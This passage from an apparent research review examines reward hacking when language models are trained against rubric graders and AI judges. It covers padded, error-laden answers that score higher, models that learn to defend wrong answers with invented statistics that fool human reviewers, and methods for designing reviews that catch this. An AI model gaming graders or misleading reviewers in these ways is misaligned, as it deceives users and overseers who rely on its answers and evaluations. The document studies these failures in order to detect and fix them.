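Those answers are a good target by the panel's standards. Before any training, the medical policy scored 0.75 out of 1 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score it got without seeing the rubric above 0.38.

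Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training reward kept rising. Growing answer length doesn't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. The practical benefit was modest. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored less than two points out of 100 below the best checkpoint, as graded by the panel.

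The signal also can't detect flaws in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model. If a rubric doesn't penalise false claims, answers written to fit it are a poor target, but the gap can still close.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers to the same 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

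The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell in all four main runs. They fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

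On HealthBench questions, the same medical policy lost only 0.42 points for factual correctness and 0.24 overall. These ratings fell less than on RubricHub questions, probably because the policy's answers grew only 1.7-fold, compared with 2.8-fold. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, but that can't explain the smaller fall, since the judges never saw a rubric and the policy was the same.

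### More false claims at a similar error rate

The factual correctness scale counts errors, so the fall in ratings doesn't show that a larger share of the claims was false. An answer gets 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. Suppose an untrained model makes 20 claims, of which 2 are false, and the trained model makes 50, of which 5 are false. Factual precision is 90% in both cases, but the rating drops from 5 to 1. The judges' instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

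Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and the total numbers of claims and false claims both increased. Mahmoud and colleagues examined how these counts related to the rubric scores on 200 questions at eight checkpoints. They only compared answers to the same question across checkpoints, because hard questions tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, and mixing questions of different difficulty would hide the effect of training. They also separated criteria that reward including something from those that penalise a fault.

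| Correlation with | Credit for including things | Credit for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| False claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As answers earned more credit for the content they included, they contained more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims barely changed. This evidence suggests that training raised the reward without improving factual precision, which meets one condition for semantic hacking. It is unknown whether any of the extra reward came from wording that signals expertise.

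A longer medical answer may still leave a reader worse off, even if it contains more true claims, because acting on five false claims is riskier than acting on two.

### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in the rubrics causes the problem. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might be wrong. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was on criteria that reward including something, while 8.6% was on criteria that reward avoiding a fault. The other 1.1% fitted neither group.

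| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaving something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

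The largest gains came from disclaimers and topic mentions, which a policy can add without knowing much about the question. Specific statements improved less, although they carried half the weight.

These rubrics can encourage or discourage jargon. One criterion in the study requires "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand". But another medical rubric from RubricHub, reproduced in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), rewards technical terms. It grades answers to a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires "radial head subluxation" and "annular ligament displacement" to appear at least twice each. A policy can meet the second criterion without giving any more information about age. It is unknown how common such criteria are.

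Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the case against the rubrics' imbalance is based on correlations. They suggest changing the rubrics and training again. Several later papers from 2026 report doing this.

### Penalising errors and padding

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same base model on the same medical collection and reproduced the reversal. They then tried several fixes and used GPT-5.4 to judge the results.

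| Training reward | Rubric criteria met | Preferred to untrained model | Factual correctness (1–7) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | – | 4.90 | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 3.77 | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 3.76 | 8,457 |
| More weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 8.5% | – | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 10.6% | 4.05 | 8,736 |
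| FORK | 32.5% | 68.0% | 4.81 | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They hardly helped, probably because each was only one of many pass-or-fail criteria. If a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, failing both lowers the reward by less than 7%, and further errors don't lower it any more.

FORK, Ryu and colleagues' own method, splits an answer into sentences and calculates the share that are both correct and necessary, which they call precision. This is stricter than factual precision, since a true but unnecessary sentence lowers it. To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches each criterion to the sentences that address it and divides one point of credit among them. If ten sentences say the same thing, each gets a tenth of a point. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold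 that the judge sets.

The reward combines precision $P$ with the weighted share of criteria met, $C$. In its simplest form it is

$$r = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

An answer that meets 36% of the criteria and has 5 correct and necessary sentences out of 20 earns 0.30. One that meets 33% of the criteria and has 5 such sentences out of 10 earns 0.40, so a policy earns more reward by cutting padding, even if it then meets slightly fewer criteria.

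The results support the view that the missing penalties caused much of the damage. But FORK's rating for factual correctness only returned to about the untrained model's level, and its gain in preference came with higher ratings for completeness and safety. The rating uses the same error count as Mahmoud and colleagues, so shorter answers also explain some of the recovery. The judge that checked sentences during training also relied on its own knowledge. On a sample of 40 answers, its correctness verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models.

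A reward with no formula for precision did nearly as well on preference. This reward came from a judge that compared each new answer with the untrained model's on coverage, necessity and correctness. The trained model won 65.4% of comparisons but met fewer of the rubric criteria (27.5%).

### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how the criteria combine. Under a weighted sum, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and still score well on the other criteria. If a rubric for a baby's fever has ten equal criteria, one of which is to seek urgent care, an answer that leaves this out but gives the other nine pieces of routine advice still earns 90%.

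Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item from the rubric without analysing it added 7.3 points out of 100, while a paraphrase added about 1. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore raise its score by replacing the key advice with the name of a rubric item. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a reward for jargon, although the rubric items were not necessarily technical.

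Under the medical rubrics, naming technical terms earned 32% as much reward as adding real substance. Under the scientific rubrics, whose criteria often ask for a derivation, it earned nothing on average.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B three times with each method. They measured coverage with HealthBench's question-specific rubrics, and appropriateness with physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

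| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up points for separate criteria caused part of the loss. Shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, which suggests length alone was not the cause. Even ProRubric left the model far below its starting point, because points from one group can still make up for failure in another.

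Appropriateness differs from factual accuracy, and the nearest check on accuracy was MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with known answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6% after training with the weighted sum but was 65.1% after training with ProRubric. An 8-billion-parameter model's score barely fell with either method. These small changes suggest that the models kept most of their medical knowledge and that training mainly changed what they wrote.

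The study also gives a reason to distrust judges without a rubric. Two such judges compared the untrained model with the one trained on the weighted sum. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. A single judge's verdict, like the GPT-5.4 ratings of FORK, could depend heavily on which model is the judge.

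### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept the rubrics and the weighted sum but ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Within a step, all answers to the same question are graded with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference score. With all grading criteria in use, the largest model's reference score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. On scientific questions, it rose from 50.4% to 57.4%.

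Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The scientific score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout.

Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and the only repeated setting gave inconsistent scores. The 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 23.2% without dropout. With half of the criteria dropped, it scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, so the second run showed no gain. The larger gains in science may be more reliable, but nobody repeated those runs.

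Dropping single criteria also works poorly when several reward nearly the same content. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, four criteria cover the anatomy behind the injury, including the one that requires "ligament laxity". If only that one is dropped, the others still reward much of the same content. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest of those gains is doubtful, because dropping criteria separately did better in an earlier pair of runs in the same setting.

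Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. The reference judge also graded answers against rubrics, so these experiments don't show whether a judge without a rubric would still prefer the untrained model.

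## Human readers and manual review

Developers often check a trained model by having people read its answers, hoping they will notice what a reward model or AI judge misses. But hurried readers who don't know the subject accept many false statements, especially confident ones, and training the model can increase the share they accept. Experts who check individual claims against sources should do better, but they need a large sample to detect even a moderate fall in accuracy.

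### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people spotted a model's mistakes before and after its reward training. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a Python program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and a correct program had to pass every test for its problem, 34 on average.

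The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task with two rewards. One came from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the other from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. For programming, the team rewarded another 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the human reviewers, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

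For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers as reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 computer science and engineering students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

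| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that reviewers judged correct, rose in all three settings, while actual correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the difficulty of the questions can't explain the increase. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, reviewers gave the wrong verdict more than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

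Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of reviewers made more mistakes with the trained model, though they made no less effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

Their comments suggest why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason to agree. Invented research findings make an answer seem expert, much as jargon does, but Wen and colleagues did not count technical terms.

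Models trained with a reward for correctness alone became more accurate, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

### The passages the model never saw

The reading results depend on a serious flaw in the training set-up. Researchers who later re-examined the code reported on a forum that the training program cut each passage to 482 tokens, when the average passage had about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–89% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the passage.

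Under these conditions, the policy had little to learn except persuasion. When the critics repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the prompts.

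The re-examination also has limits. It retested only one of the three settings, and the critics did not show the new model's answers to human reviewers. In the programming task, they found a milder version of the problem. The program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

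Wen and colleagues replied that training software often shortens texts. They also said they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long document for every answer.

The results from the human reviewers still hold. The reviewers had the full passage, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points after the policy was trained. So a policy trained against a scorer that can't see the evidence can learn to make wrong answers convincing to people who can see it. The study doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect when the policy and the scorer both have the information they need. Open medical questions fall between these two cases, because the reward model usually has no source text but may have learned some of the facts in training.

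### Confident wording and technical wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's style hides its errors. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious, assertive, simple or technical. The technical instruction asked the models to write like an expert, using long words and technical terms. Crowdworkers, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully themselves.

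| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 |

The crowdworkers missed most errors in nearly every style, and they missed more when the wording was assertive. The researchers found slightly more errors in assertive answers than in answers with no style instruction, while the crowdworkers found half as many. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that assertiveness made the model more accurate.

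Technical wording showed no such effect. The gap was 18.6% for technical answers and 20.3% for simple ones, but with 300 answers spread over five styles, each style has only about 60, so the difference is about one answer. The gap differed by 17 points between cautious and assertive answers, which is harder to explain by chance. Technical terms are less intimidating in a product description than in a medical answer, so the result may not apply to medicine or law.

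A separate test showed that a reader's overall impression of an answer can affect their judgement of its facts. The researchers paired some questions with answers written for different ones. These answers were off topic but no less accurate than usual, and the researchers told the crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more of these answers as factually wrong than of the matching answers. A professional tone might have the opposite effect and make the facts look better.

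Errors also had little influence on overall ratings, which came from a different group of people. A refusal to answer lowered the rating most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Answers got higher ratings when they seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53). Those correlations don't prove that style raised the ratings, because better answers might also sound more assertive.

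### Empty lectures and irrelevant brain scans

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported hiring an actor to lecture as "Dr Fox", a supposed authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The lecture was lively but had no real content, and an audience that included psychiatrists and psychologists rated it favourably. The researchers concluded that an attractive delivery could make people believe they had learned something.

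The 1973 Doctor Fox study went too far in concluding that a lecture with little content can give students the illusion of having learned. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original video to several groups of students, who again rated the lecture highly. But when asked, the students did not believe they had learned anything. Similarly, a reviewer asked only for an overall rating might give an empty answer a good score, but judge it differently when asked what it says.

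An early follow-up with 207 students, whose abstract Discover magazine reprinted, varied the delivery and the amount of content in lectures. Students rated lectures with more content higher only when the delivery was dull. Their scores on a 26-question test rose with content even when the delivery was lively, and lively delivery also raised those scores. However, these experiments varied a speaker's manner rather than the vocabulary of a text.

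Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience to written explanations are closer to the case of a language model's answers. One test item describes a finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that people have trouble setting aside what they know. A bad one is that people are worse at judging others' knowledge than their own, which only restates the finding. The researchers add a sentence saying that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. This sentence doesn't improve either explanation, but it can raise the explanations' ratings.

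*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that explanations with irrelevant neuroscience were rated 0.34 on average, and those without it 0.11, on a scale from −3 to 3. Making an explanation longer separately raised its rating by about the same amount. Quality mattered more, with good explanations scoring 0.71 points above bad ones. In a second study, people choosing between a good and a bad explanation generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

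Their third study compared technical terms such as "fMRI imaging" with plain references to brain scans, and the ratings did not differ. The reference to the brain seems to have impressed people, whether or not the words were technical. Other kinds of jargon may work differently. Weisberg and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eriksson in which mathematical jargon made research seem better, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing being explained.

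### How well the neuroscience effect replicates

Irrelevant neuroscience has a small effect on people's judgments, according to a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people cited in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or reached a jury verdict.

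Expertise reduces the effect. In a preregistered online study with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In the original 2008 experiments, neuroscience experts rated good explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

Väth's classroom results, from 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022, showed little sign of the effect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 by itself and 0.28 with the neuroscience added. The bad one averaged −0.04 by itself and 0.07 with the neuroscience added. All of these students read versions of a single item, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

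The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that brain images make a text more credible. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on a report of this effect. When their attempts failed, they ran 10 replications with nearly 2,000 people. Weisberg and colleagues count the paper among several failures to replicate the effect.

Readers' existing opinions also affect how persuasive they find technical explanations. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants read about a hypothetical brain study. They found its neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their beliefs and judged the identical study harshly when it didn't. Every version included neuroscience, so the experiments can't show how much the neuroscience added. But they suggest that a reviewer who already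 believes a false claim will be more easily impressed by a technical argument for it.

### Long words that count against the writer

Other evidence suggests that needless complexity makes a writer look worse. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect.

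In the first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from a graduate school application and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer used the original extracts and versions with some or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the original extracts averaged 0.67, the partly altered ones −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

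Automatic replacement could produce clumsy or inaccurate sentences, so the second experiment compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Students who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, both when they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 out of 7) and when they didn't (4.7 against 4.0). The third experiment replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with simpler ones. The author's rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80, even though the thesaurus was as likely to introduce errors as before. Oppenheimer attributes these results to people finding complex text harder to read and holding the effort against the author.

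All three results are in the same direction, but none is strong. Oppenheimer reports each as statistically significant, yet ordinary two-sided tests on his figures give p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. The participants were students at one university, and they judged the author, not whether the text was true.

The neuroscience and long-word findings are compatible, because the sentence about brain scans seems to supply a cause, while Oppenheimer's long words only made familiar content harder to read. Jargon should therefore help an answer most when it introduces a mechanism the reader can't assess, such as the false claim about angiotensin II in the blood pressure example. It should hurt when the reader can tell that plainer words would do, which fits lay readers' preference for the plain version in matched pairs. None of these studies tested this prediction on language model answers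 with true and false mechanisms.

### Designing a review that can detect the fault

Most of the reviewers in these experiments judged whole answers, and many had little time or no special knowledge of the subject. A developer can change all three of these conditions.

**Sampling.** The developer should choose the checkpoints before reading any answers, and include the starting model, the final one and a few from the period when jargon or reward rose fastest. Each checkpoint should answer the same randomly chosen questions. Reading only the highest-scoring answers would give a distorted picture, because those are most likely to have fooled the scorer. Wen and colleagues point out that a convincing wrong answer can also mislead developers who make casual spot checks, since they are human readers themselves.

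**Blinding.** Reviewers should see the answers in random order, without knowing the reward or which checkpoint wrote each one. Wen and colleagues also had no reviewer judge the same question twice, since having judged it once would give the reviewer an advantage the second time. Jargon makes blinding harder, because reviewers can guess where an answer came from if late checkpoints use far more of it.

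One solution is to have one person split each answer into atomic claims and rewrite them in plain language. For example, "Vasodilation reduces systemic vascular resistance" becomes "when blood vessels widen, blood flows through them more easily". Terms with no everyday equivalent, such as angiotensin II, should stay in the rewrite with a short definition. A second person then judges the claims without seeing the answer, so an impression of the whole answer can't affect the verdict.

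A rewrite can accidentally correct an error or lose a claim, so someone other than the rewriter should compare a sample of rewrites with the originals. This matters even more if a language model does the rewriting, because it may replace an error with the right answer.

Plain rewrites also expose empty answers. The invented empty answer about blood pressure becomes roughly "Exercise and blood pressure are related in complicated ways, and everyone is different," which is clearly neither a yes nor a no. The person who splits up each answer should record whether it addresses the question and how many claims it contains, because a policy can reduce its errors by giving less information, as Sahoo and Shenk's legal model did.

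The developer can also use the rewrites to test the reviewers, by showing each claim to some of them in its original wording and to others in plain language. If reviewers accept more false claims in the technical version, the jargon is misleading them. Hosking and colleagues could only approximate this comparison, because their technical and simple answers made different claims.

Reviewers should know the field and have enough time to look things up. In Hosking's experiment, the researchers found nearly five times as many errors as the crowdworkers did in answers written without a style instruction. Screening reviewers also helps. Wen and colleagues gave trial tasks to 45 candidates for the reading work and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially any who simply agreed with the model. For the programming work, they kept 10 of 20 candidates.

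Even an expert can see a familiar term and assume that the sentence around it is right. Reviewers should therefore cite a source for each verdict. Three verdicts are enough: the source supports the claim, the source contradicts it, or the reviewer found no evidence either way. Without the third option, reviewers would have to guess about obscure claims and invented studies, which are often impossible to disprove.

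At least two reviewers should judge some of the claims independently. The developer should measure their agreement carefully, because false claims are usually a minority. Two reviewers who each mark 10% of claims false at random will agree on 82% of them. Their score is 0 on Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, but 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used. The crowdworkers' AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors, compared with 0.94 for refusals, is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A more informative measure is how often a second reviewer also rejects a claim that the first one rejected, which is only 10% of the time for the random pair.

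Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong if they share a misconception. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, the developer can add some claims known to be false and count how many the reviewers catch.

### How many claims to check

Suppose 10% of the starting model's claims are false, and the developer wants to know whether training has raised this to 15%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of claims to check at each checkpoint:

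$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares of false claims. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the review 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. With $p_1 = 0.10$ and $p_2 = 0.15$, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.0025} \approx 680$$

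This assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer often aren't. A model that misunderstands how exercise affects blood vessels may make several related mistakes. If reviewers check $m$ claims per answer and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the number of claims has to rise by a factor of

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 2.9. The review then needs about 1,980 claims from 99 answers at each checkpoint. Checking a random selection of claims from more answers takes less work:

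| Claims checked per answer | Factor $D$ | Claims per checkpoint | Answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 680 | 680 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 960 | 191 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1,300 | 130 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,980 | 99 |

If each verdict takes five minutes, comparing two checkpoints takes about 330 hours with 20 claims per answer and 160 hours with five. Having a second reviewer check every claim would double the hours. Automated checkers can reduce the time needed, but people still have to check their accuracy.

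The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which a small pilot review can replace with an estimate. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the number of answers required from 99 to about 229. Using the same questions at both checkpoints can reduce that number, because a hard question tends to produce errors at both. If error rates correlate at 0.5 between checkpoints, and the analysis compares answers question by question, about half as many answers are enough.

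Smaller changes need far larger samples. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,840 independent claims per checkpoint, or more than 550 answers with 20 claims each. A review of 99 answers would usually miss such a rise. A result of "no significant change" should therefore come with a confidence interval that shows how large a rise is still possible.

Reviewers who miss errors also need a larger sample. If they catch only 70% of false claims, a rise from 10% to 15% looks like a rise from 7% to 10.5%. Detecting that takes about 1,020 independent claims instead of 680, or 148 answers with 20 claims each. A larger sample can make up for missed errors only if reviewers miss the same share at every checkpoint. Hosking's crowdworkers missed a larger share in assertive answers, so they reported a fall in errors when the researchers found a rise. Reviewing more answers would have increased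 their confidence in the fall without correcting it.

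## Observations of released models

Developers can compare checkpoints but seldom share them, so outside researchers usually have only the finished model or, at best, that model and the base model it came from. They have studied the wording and the accuracy of released models, but rarely both in the same answers.

### Wording: academic words after preference training

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares two versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Llama Base was trained only to predict text. Llama Instruct was trained further, including with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses human comparisons without a separate reward model. Both versions wrote continuations of the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The table shows how often some of the fastest-growing words occurred per million words.

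| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The 80-fold rise in "nuanced" is imprecise, because 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in the whole Base sample. The 29-fold rise in "underscore" is more reliable, because it starts from about ten uses. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human researchers did in their second halves.

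Most of the words in the table belong to academic style and aren't technical terms. They can still make an answer sound expert, as "nuanced" did in the empty answer about blood pressure.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had Instruct write many abstracts from the same notes and chose 30 pairs in which the abstracts were nearly equal in length but one contained far more of these words. They recruited 400 people from Africa and Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After dropping nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 choices. People picked the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

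The evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5% and includes an even split. (The tiny p-value reported for this analysis comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.)

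A true preference of 52.4% would also be too small to explain the change in wording by itself, at least if the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of $\beta = 0.1$. That preference would multiply the odds of the favoured kind of abstract by about 2.6 at the optimum, far less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". Either the penalty was weaker, or other parts of the training contributed.

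When the wordier-sounding abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward tentatively suggest that the word stood out and put readers off. Nobody checked whether the abstracts were accurate.

### Wording: impressions of 2026 models

Observations of leading 2026 models are less rigorous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in a regular newsletter, called AI writing "increasingly a tough read" and singled out Claude's. Mowshowitz also wondered, in *AI #176 Part 1*, whether the people who mind are unusual. This is one experienced reader's impression, and a text can be tiring for reasons other than jargon.

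OpenAI says on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to include only relevant context in its documents and to leave out unnecessary repetition. This is the developer's aim, and it concerns padding more than vocabulary.

The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, drew a complaint closer to reward hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. The complaint was about misread requests and tasks that grew beyond their scope, not jargon, though a model like that might well use jargon to get a higher rating.

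### Wording and accuracy: "Machine Bullshit"

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured both misleading wording and truthfulness. They use "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, meaning statements made without regard for whether they are true. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model appears to believe with what it claims:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

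Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it. The claim $y$ is 1 if the model presents the statement to the user as true and 0 if it presents it as false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$ over many statements.

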